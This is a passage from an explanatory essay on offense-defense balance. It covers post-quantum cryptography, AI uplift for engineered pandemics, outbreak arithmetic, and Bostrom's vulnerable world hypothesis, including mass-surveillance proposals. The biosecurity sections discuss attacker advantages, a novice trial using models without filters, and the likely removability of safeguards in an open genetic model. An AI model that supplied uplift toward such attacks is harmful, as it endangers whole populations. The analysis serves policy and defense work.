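The replacements could also be weak. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. This work is unrelated to the secret discoveries. At the key sizes people use, the attack is slower than existing methods, and cryptographers who reviewed it estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Still, Anthropic said in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics both standards use. Another paper released that day strengthened the case for a related but less efficient kind of mathematics.

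The reviewers recommended continuing the transition, because the older algorithms are much easier for a quantum computer to break. They also encouraged hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics. The hybrid that Google recommends for web traffic uses both an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both to read a message. Finally, the reviewers advised building systems that let operators replace one algorithm without redesigning the rest. The NSA asks for the same in new equipment, including spare memory and processing power for algorithms that don't exist yet.

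## Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic would start with someone altering or building a contagious pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease) and releasing it on purpose. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it, so one release could be enough. That makes engineered pandemics a one-success domain. People also can't remove their vulnerability to infectious disease the way they can eliminate a weak algorithm by replacing it everywhere, because a vaccine against one pathogen usually gives little protection against the rest.

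Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). But Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, points out that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make the antidote or vaccine (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). If attackers and defenders learn equally from AI, it might seem that neither gains an advantage.

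### Five asymmetries in biology

In August 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which asks whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They conclude that attackers do. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes the five asymmetries they describe:

| Asymmetry | Who benefits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | A pathogen multiplies by itself, while defenders have to discover, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine or drug |
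| Cost | Attackers | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions |
| Number of threats | Attackers | There are over 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, and the attacker picks one |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | An attacker can try again after a failed experiment, while one failure of defense could cause a global catastrophe |
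| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders | Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better laboratories and open science, while attackers have to work in secret |

The RAND report is not specifically about AI, but most of these asymmetries would remain if both sides had the same AI. For example, suppose an attack costs $500,000 and preparing for it costs $10 billion. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, the defender still has to spend 20,000 times as much as the attacker. Governments can afford the resulting $1 billion, but many more people could afford an attack that costs $50,000 instead of $500,000.

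The number of threats also matters more here than in the search for software flaws, because governments announce which vaccines they have, while the attacker in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't know which flaws the defender has found. If vaccines covered 90% of the plausible threats, they would stop 90% of attackers who chose at random but none of those who chose from the remaining 10%. Attackers have less choice than this suggests, because most of the 1,500 pathogens don't spread easily enough between people to cause a pandemic, and an attacker with limited skill may be unable to make any that do.

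The ability to fail and try again is probably the weakest of attackers' four advantages in engineered pandemics. A criminal who guesses a password wrongly can guess again a second later, but someone who fails in a secret laboratory may have infected themselves, alarmed a supplier or alerted the police.

The asymmetry in speed is the hardest to offset with equal AI, because the two sides do their slow work at different times.

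### What a week of delay costs

Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design the code for an mRNA vaccine in hours, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026), so design is no longer the slow part of developing a vaccine. These vaccines instruct the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the pathogen, which teaches the immune system to recognize it. The first Covid-19 vaccines still took 326 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days, according to *The Defender's Advantage*.

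If infections double every week, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/7) in t days. An outbreak of 100 infections would grow about 140-fold, to 14,000, in 50 days and about 20,000-fold, to two million, in 100 days.

Suppose a 100-day response consists of 10 days to design the vaccine, 40 days of trials, and 50 days to manufacture and distribute it. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the stage that AI speeds up:

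| Change | Days until people have the vaccine | Growth in infections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20,000-fold |
| Design becomes ten times faster | 91 | 8,200-fold |
| Trials, manufacture and distribution become twice as fast | 55 | 230-fold |
| All stages become twice as fast | 50 | 140-fold |
| No stage becomes faster, but infections double every two weeks | 100 | 140-fold |

Making design ten times faster more than halves the number of infections, but doubling the speed of the other stages prevents far more, and AI has less influence over those stages. AI can help plan a trial and analyze its results, but the volunteers' immune systems still take weeks to respond, some side effects take time to appear, and a factory can fill only so many vials a day. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts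 Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Attackers also have to do slow laboratory work, but they do it before the release, when no outbreak is growing. A delay of several months mainly raises their risk of getting caught. For defenders who start after the release, infections double with each week of delay. Equal AI could therefore save both sides the same number of days and still leave the defenders far behind the outbreak.

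Real epidemics don't double at a steady rate, because people change their behavior and those infected usually become immune for a while. They can spread much faster than in this example. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) reports that Covid-19 infected over a billion people in China within about six weeks.

Defenders also lose time before they know that anything is wrong. If a single infection doubles every week from the day of release, the totals by the time a response takes effect are:

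| When defenders notice | Response takes 50 days | Response takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 days | 20,000 | 2.8 million |
| After 100 days | 2.8 million | 400 million |

Detecting an outbreak a day earlier helps as much as responding to it a day faster. RAND (2025) asks governments to prepare for scenarios including a "silent" pathogen, which infects much of the population before anyone has recognizable symptoms. Doctors would notice such an outbreak too late, no matter how quickly they could then get a vaccine.

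### A trial with 153 novices

All this assumes that somebody can make the pathogen. The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In one study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience could use a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 chosen at random could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease. Staff taught them safety but not how to do the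 tasks.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, so the main measure showed no sign of a benefit (p = 0.759). The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (AI made success less likely) to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

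The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Participants also worked in a laboratory with equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the stages into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, whereas a determined group could take years and recruit someone with training.

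The trial's models are now old. It mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in about the last two weeks.

### Newer models and the remaining obstacles

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026, is a new analysis of the trial by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND. It examines one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

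According to the laboratory notebooks, many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and all 12 successes came from this group. If everyone had followed such a plan, the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, not 21%. The others might have done worse than that even with a correct plan, because people who plan well may also be better in the laboratory. Still, AI didn't help partly because its advice was wrong, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They think a new trial could show a larger benefit.

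Another study had already found a larger benefit on computer-based tasks. Novices answered 5% of the questions correctly without AI and 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests. *Novice Uplift?* objects that 17% is still low and that the participants did no laboratory work.

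How much the need for hands-on skill protects the public is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, as thousands of high-school students do. They consider expert judgment a much better barrier because it usually takes years to acquire. Such judgment includes working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented.

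AI models were still weak at some of that judgment in September 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave them records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory had decided. This weakness slows vaccine developers as well as attackers. It may not last, because one-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

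Even with better advice, attackers must also obtain materials, set up a laboratory without attracting attention, and carry out the attack. Few people want to do this, and those who do usually lack the training, which is one reason biological attacks have been rare. Most of the experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about skilled people than about novices. Tests by AI companies support this view, since models generally sped up experts but often confused beginners. A trial with novices can't measure the risk from a trained scientist with a grudge, who already has the judgment the models lack.

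Experts disagree about how far AI has changed the danger. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times in September that the net effect of today's chatbots was relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*. Endy was more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data, some of which can already design working viruses that don't exist in nature. Steph Guerra, the lead researcher on a RAND report about AI and biological weapons, said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects something much worse within a year, possibly an attack that affects a whole society, according to the Irish Times. The newspaper also describes research showing that the militant group Boko Haram used several AI chatbots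 to help design explosives. This shows that some violent groups are willing to use AI to develop weapons, although the case didn't involve biology.

### Defenders' money and access

Defenders have only one advantage in the RAND list, better access to tools and knowledge, but it is large. No terrorist group has laboratories comparable to those of a major drug company. In 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

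Defenders also have access to some AI that attackers don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet people who want to use their models' advanced biological abilities. Axios reports that Anthropic has kept protein design and other research skills out of the generally available version of its most capable model. In September the company said it had blocked several people who might have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. As with Project Glasswing, these restrictions protect people by making access unequal. But they don't cover the specialized programs biologists use to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, and anyone can download most of those programs. According to Transformer, researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the programs with more potential for misuse were no less likely to be freely available.

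Governments can also control physical supplies, which is useful because an attacker can't download them. In autumn 2026, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

But the richer side does not always spend its money on defense. According to a workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the United States stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House office that coordinated them, and withdrew from the World Health Organization. The summary adds that many experts consider the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. The government also laid off almost a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025, according to Transformer, and *The Defender's Advantage* criticizes its retreat from research on mRNA,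 the technology behind the fastest vaccines. In the contest success function, D fell while AI was raising A. Better models can't make up for these cuts if nobody is left to run the trials.

### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks for future work, but their four conditions for OD-scaling show why some defenses are more promising than others.

Vaccines probably meet three of the conditions. An attack with a given pathogen is unlikely to succeed if most people have taken a good vaccine against it (local defense superiority). An attacker can look for a pathogen without a vaccine (gap exploitation), and one success is enough for the whole attack to succeed (aggregative success). But vaccines do not meet the saturation condition, because there is no fixed list of pathogens to work through. An altered version of a familiar pathogen may also escape an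 existing vaccine. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. This can improve defenders' odds, but each family still needs its own work.

Other defenses don't depend on which pathogen the attacker chooses. Respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter the air, stop many kinds of particles. Ventilation, filters and disinfection can make indoor air safer for everyone in a building. Laboratories can also examine all the genetic material in sewage, which may reveal a new pathogen before doctors see an unusual number of patients. A pathogen can have countless genetic variants, but it can spread between people in only a few ways, and defenders might be able to guard against all of them.

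They don't even have to cover them perfectly. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people that each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections, and R would be 3 without any protection. If defenses prevent a share c of transmission, R falls to 3(1 − c). The table shows the new infections in the fifth round of transmission for this pathogen and for one that is twice as contagious, ignoring immunity:

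| Share of transmission prevented | R starts at 3 | R starts at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,300 | 777,600 |
| Half | 759 | 24,300 |
| Two-thirds | 100 | 3,200 |
| 80% | 8 | 249 |
| 90% | Fewer than 1 | 8 |

Defenders contain the first pathogen by preventing more than two-thirds of its transmission, and the second by preventing more than five-sixths. Beyond that point, a new infection leads to only a short chain of others. With R at 0.6, the whole chain averages 1.5 further infections. Defenders can therefore leave many small gaps and still stop the outbreak. This makes saturation more forgiving than in the search for software flaws, where an attacker may need only the one flaw that defenders missed.

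Whether respirators and clean air can push R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1 depends on how widely people use them. Suppose they prevent 90% of transmission wherever they are used, and R starts at 3. If they cover the places where 80% of transmission would happen, R falls to 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks. If they cover only 60%, R is 1.38 and the outbreak grows. Even when the average R is below 1, the disease can keep spreading in a town or prison where hardly anyone has protection.

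More dangerous pathogens would make saturation harder. RAND also asks governments to prepare for one that multiplies and persists in the environment, so that people could catch it without meeting anyone infected. Wearing a respirator at work would not be enough if the air at home were also dangerous. The calculation is also of little use for a pathogen that doesn't spread between people, since all the harm would come from the original release.

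These defenses may avoid the problem of speed because people can prepare them years before an outbreak, when a week's delay doesn't give infections time to double. Factories can't make a respirator for everyone in the first week of an outbreak, and builders can't refit every school. Some vaccine preparation can also happen early. The Belfer report proposes that hospitals keep permanent clinical trial teams with contracts already in place, and that the government reserve factory capacity for emergencies. AI could help with the design and planning, but the benefit depends on governments paying for equipment that may sit unused for years.

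### The dispute over building defenses first

Building defenses before attackers are ready has become a popular idea among people who worry about AI. Buterin calls his version "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. It builds on Bostrom's older proposal of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives a fair account of the idea's appeal before criticizing some versions of it. Nobody can safely release a dangerous pathogen to test precautions, and it is hard to predict or regulate every new laboratory tool. If everyone already has vaccines and treatments, it matters less who gets hold of the tools. Respirators and clean air would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes.

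Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less confident that defenders can catch up. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that attackers have the advantage in biology, although he thinks future technology could conceivably change that. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, according to excerpts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions. If he is right about the timing, defenders may have some years to prepare but can't count on many.

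Supporters also hope that good defenses will discourage attacks, since an attacker who expects little effect has less reason to try. The Belfer report calls this "deterrence by resilience." It is plausible for a government or an organized group with a political aim, but less so for the disturbed individuals who worry Amodei most, whose behavior is unpredictable and often irrational. Defenses would still limit the harm such a person could do, but might not deter them.

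*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* warns of a "cult of the defensive", an exaggerated faith that new technology can make attacks pointless. Its central objection is that a defense in one conflict can move the danger to another, as in its hypothetical case where border walls made a neighbor less afraid to use its biological weapons. Pandemic defenses could have a similar effect. A government considering a contagious weapon has to fear that the disease will spread back to its own people. If filters and stockpiles cut a country's expected losses from any outbreak by 90%, that includes outbreaks its own government starts. A rival may then see those stockpiles as preparation for an attack. The essay compares this to anti-missile defenses, which can make a nuclear rival less secure and therefore more dangerous.

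The objection is strongest against defenses that only one side has, such as a vaccine that a government develops in secret against its own weapon. Respirators and air filters protect against pathogens from any source, so a country that shares this equipment with its neighbors reduces the harm an attack could do to them and gives them less reason to fear its own preparations. The objection hardly applies to a lone attacker, who has no population to protect and probably wasn't deterred by the risk of the disease spreading back. The essay accepts that some defensive technology is very promising in biology, but argues against relying on technology alone and calls for more effort on alliances, investigating threats and stopping attackers before they act.

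## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, asks what would happen if some invention made mass destruction easy for ordinary people and nobody could block the attacks. Engineered pandemics are the closest real example of this danger.

### The urn of inventions and easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a large urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been gray (somewhat harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, since governments have never been especially careful about what people invent. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

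Nuclear weapons were a gray ball. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known how hard it would be to turn into a bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen estimates that buying the energy of a one-kiloton explosion as electricity would cost about $50,000.

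In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, making a nuclear bomb requires only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement. Szilard might have tried to keep this secret, but he would have had to explain the danger to other physicists to persuade them to stay quiet. The government could have closed physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Because one person can reveal the secret, it becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If 100 people know it and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.6%.

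Governments could also have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but they could never have found them all. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed before states restore order with constant searches, networks of informers and on-the-spot executions. People then live without electricity or glass. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build them.

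### The hypothesis and its four types

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, he means a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, or the death of at least 15% of the world's people. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share.

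The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing: states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. Limited global governance: states have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
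3. Diverse motivations: many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization might survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition in time. A period of vulnerability also ends if someone invents an affordable protection.

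He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and only some of them turn on an imbalance between offense and defense:

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | Offense-defense imbalance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Yes |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Partly |
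| 2b | Worse global warming | Vast numbers of people each gain from doing a little damage | No |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users overlook | No |

In the "safe first strike" example, a nuclear power can destroy its rival's whole arsenal, perhaps because someone has invented an easy way to track missile submarines. Attacking an arsenal has become easier than protecting it, but war is likely because of the reward for striking first, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as a separate matter. Other Type-2a cases involve no attack. For example, a developer racing to build superintelligent AI might launch an unsafe system because it fears that a less careful rival will finish first.

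In the "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have judged the chance of this negligible, but experts' calculations can be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

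The equal-defenders argument is about deliberate attacks, so Type 1 tests it most directly. A Type-1 technology doesn't have to be extremely easy to use if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to last only a few years. One successful team could cause that disaster. Devastation by easily built nuclear bombs would take hundreds of attackers, though they would not have to cooperate or even know about one another.

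### Why matching the attacker does not protect a city

If everyone in the easy-nukes world had a bomb, the residents of a city couldn't use theirs to stop one hidden in a parked van, only to threaten revenge.

If everyone also has the same AI, residents can ask it for a defense, but it can only find one that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects a city from a nuclear explosion. If so, F(A, D) hardly changes no matter how much the defender spends on shielding the city. The city then lacks local defense superiority, one of the conditions under which growth eventually favored the defender in the invasion model.

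*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) draws the same contrast for knowledge. If an attacker and a defender both learn about a software flaw, the defender can often patch it, but if both learn how to build nuclear weapons, the attacker benefits more. Even a defender with better AI may be unable to counter an attack. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one.

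A defense may also be possible in principle but not work well enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts that the United States tried to build a shield against nuclear missiles in the 1980s, but an impermeable one proved unfeasible despite heavy spending. That shield would have had to stop missiles from a known enemy, whereas in the easy-nukes world a bomb could come from anyone and need not arrive by missile.

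States have relied on deterrence instead. Many strategists believe that the nuclear standoff became more stable in the 1960s, once each superpower could strike back after a surprise attack. Deterrence works against governments because they have a country to lose. Barak's argument about North Korea similarly depends on stronger countries being able to punish a weaker one. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it is hard to punish a suicide terrorist. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker, because some people would attack anyway.

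In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen gives a real example of such people: Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. In the 1990s its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks harmed thousands but fell far short of its aims. Nielsen worries that advanced AI could give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

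### How many attempts defenders have to stop

Suppose 100 million people have the means to carry out an attack, one in a million of them tries, and half the attempts would succeed if nobody intervened. That makes 100 attempts and 50 expected successes. If a single success is enough to cause the loss that matters, even one of these is too many. To keep the expected number of successes below 0.1, defenders have to stop more than 99.8% of the attempts.

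| People with the means | Attempts | Expected successes if nobody intervenes | Share of attempts defenders must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.5 | Over 80% |
| 10 million | 10 | 5 | Over 98% |
| 100 million | 100 | 50 | Over 99.8% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 500 | Over 99.98% |

For comparison, the United Arab Emirates intercepted 94% of the Iranian drones it detected. If defenders stopped 94% of the attempts in the 100-million row, three would still succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be about 95%.

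These chances assume that the attempts are independent, so one attacker's success or failure doesn't change the probability of another's. An expected 0.1 successes then means roughly a 10% chance of at least one. If many attackers copied the same plan, they would tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps depending on whether defenders knew the plan. Real attackers also influence one another, and Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack would give other people the idea.

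The risk also accumulates over time. If 100 people tried every year and defenders kept the expected number of successes at 0.1 per year, the chance of at least one success within a decade would still be about 63%.

If AI gives ten times as many people the means to attack, defenders must cut the share of attempts they miss from one in 500 to one in 5,000 to keep the risk the same. Giving police equally capable AI does not guarantee that reduction.

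The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest number in the calculation and a reasonable place to challenge the hypothesis, because nobody has measured it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon regardless of punishment. But if the figure were one in a billion, the expected number of successful attacks among 100 million people with the means would be only 0.05, even without any policing.

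If making people less willing to attack halved the number of attackers, defenders would still have to stop 99.6% of attempts. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of attackers would reduce the overall risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall within any of four successive tenfold ranges. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only about 8% of the time, when the number needed lies between the new total and the old one.

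### Preventing attacks instead of blocking them

When defenders can't protect a target with something like a shield or a vaccine, they can try to reduce the number of attempted attacks that reach it. This kind of prevention can succeed even where blocking an attack at the target is hopeless.

Building better defenses first, as Buterin and others propose, may still remove some dangers. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about this strategy because it has to work in every domain where a weapon of mass destruction is possible. If there were ten such domains and defenders had an independent 90% chance of success in each, they would succeed in all ten only about 35% of the time. Buterin builds on an older proposal by Bostrom, who accepts that putting defenses first can't by itself solve a vulnerability if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Bostrom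 concentrates on policing and global governance, and treats restrictions on access as partial protection.

#### Restricting access

The top row of the table shows the effect of restricting access. If only 100,000 people have the means to attack, and they are no more inclined to do so than anyone else, the expected number of successful attacks is below 0.1 even without policing. Control of plutonium and enriched uranium has worked roughly like this. In biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people don't buy their own synthesis machines, and that some laboratories should check their staff's backgrounds. As a general rule, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes spreading technologies that favor defense widely and withholding those that favor offense and could cause a catastrophe.

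Restricting ingredients fails if they are as common as glass and batteries. AI can help companies screen orders, but it can also supply some of the expertise that attackers lack, and developers find it hard to restrict AI itself. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen cites Evo 2, an openly released model trained on genetic data. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model was very bad at generating viruses that infect people. He thinks users could almost certainly remove this protection with further training. Drug developers have a legitimate reason to try, since some gene therapies use modified human viruses.

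#### Preventive policing

If access can't be restricted, states would have to catch people while they are preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of global economic output.

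AI makes this feasible, because people could never watch eight billion recordings. But it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose it catches all 100 attackers among the 100 million people with the means and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. The police would then have 100,000 innocent suspects, or 1,000 for each real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter. Even by that standard, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

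Whether policing can work also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from ordinary activity. Police have a chance of stopping someone who spends months assembling unusual equipment, but very little chance of stopping someone who needs ten minutes with a window pane and a battery.

Equal access to AI is of limited help here because preventive policing requires legal authority and officers who can arrive in time. A householder with the best available model still has no right to search a neighbor's garage, so ordinary people's AI can't take the state's place in this work.

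#### Global governance

National policing leaves a gap if some countries don't take part. Suppose 98% of the people who have the means live in states that stop every attempt, and the other two million live in states that stop none. Those two million make two attempts, with one expected success, which is ten times the limit of 0.1. Bostrom compares a country that refuses to monitor its citizens to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses for admirable reasons such as a constitutional right to privacy.

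He therefore argues that some vulnerabilities would require both strong policing and a global authority able to make every state do its part. In principle, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on other states, so the argument doesn't require this authority to be fair. AI could make it easier to check whether states are keeping an agreement, but it can't give them a reason to sign one. The precedents for such agreements are mixed. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they have kept large nuclear arsenals for decades, even though everyone accepts that these are dangerous.

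### The dangers of surveillance

Bostrom regards the drawbacks of these measures as serious, but he says little about them because he thinks they are already well known. Better surveillance could help despots put down rebellions. It could also let an intolerant majority impose its views on people now protected by anonymity, and people who know they are being recorded may become timid and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology took hold in it, no other country would be left as an example of a better way.

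AI makes these dangers worse for the same reason it makes surveillance cheap. A ruler who relies on human police has to keep their loyalty, whereas a centralized AI police force might suppress any resistance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that systems that help governments analyze huge streams of data could enable surveillance and social control.

Waiting for a clear threat would avoid these drawbacks for now, but Bostrom doubts that there would be enough warning. A blogger might work out within days how to misuse a newly published laboratory result, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. States could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off, but this would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control that a future government only has to turn on. As safeguards, states could require several independent bodies to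 approve any use of the system and show officials only the information they need. He also suggests that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on surveillance and global governance. The case for them depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and readers have to weigh it against everything else they know about power. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) weighs the costs and benefits and concludes that constant worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, since one can take the hypothesis seriously and still judge the remedy too dangerous.

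Nielsen looks for a way around the dilemma with "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while giving strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. Some existing methods do part of this. Encryption can let a company check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without either side revealing its data, and inspectors may be able to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. These methods check one specific thing at a known place, which is far easier than watching for an unknown weapon in any kitchen. Nielsen wrote in 2026 that nobody yet knows how to build the general version.

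### Hanson's objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Many people in the technology industry were saying that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking and so on. Hanson was skeptical because nobody had produced data showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equal in theoretical lethality per dollar, and that there was no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

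The lack of a trend is a good objection to the claim that the world is visibly sliding toward easy nukes, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows for a sudden jump. In the easy-nukes world, the damage individuals could do would have stayed roughly flat until someone published the recipe. Still, centuries of invention without such a discovery should lower our estimate of how likely one is.

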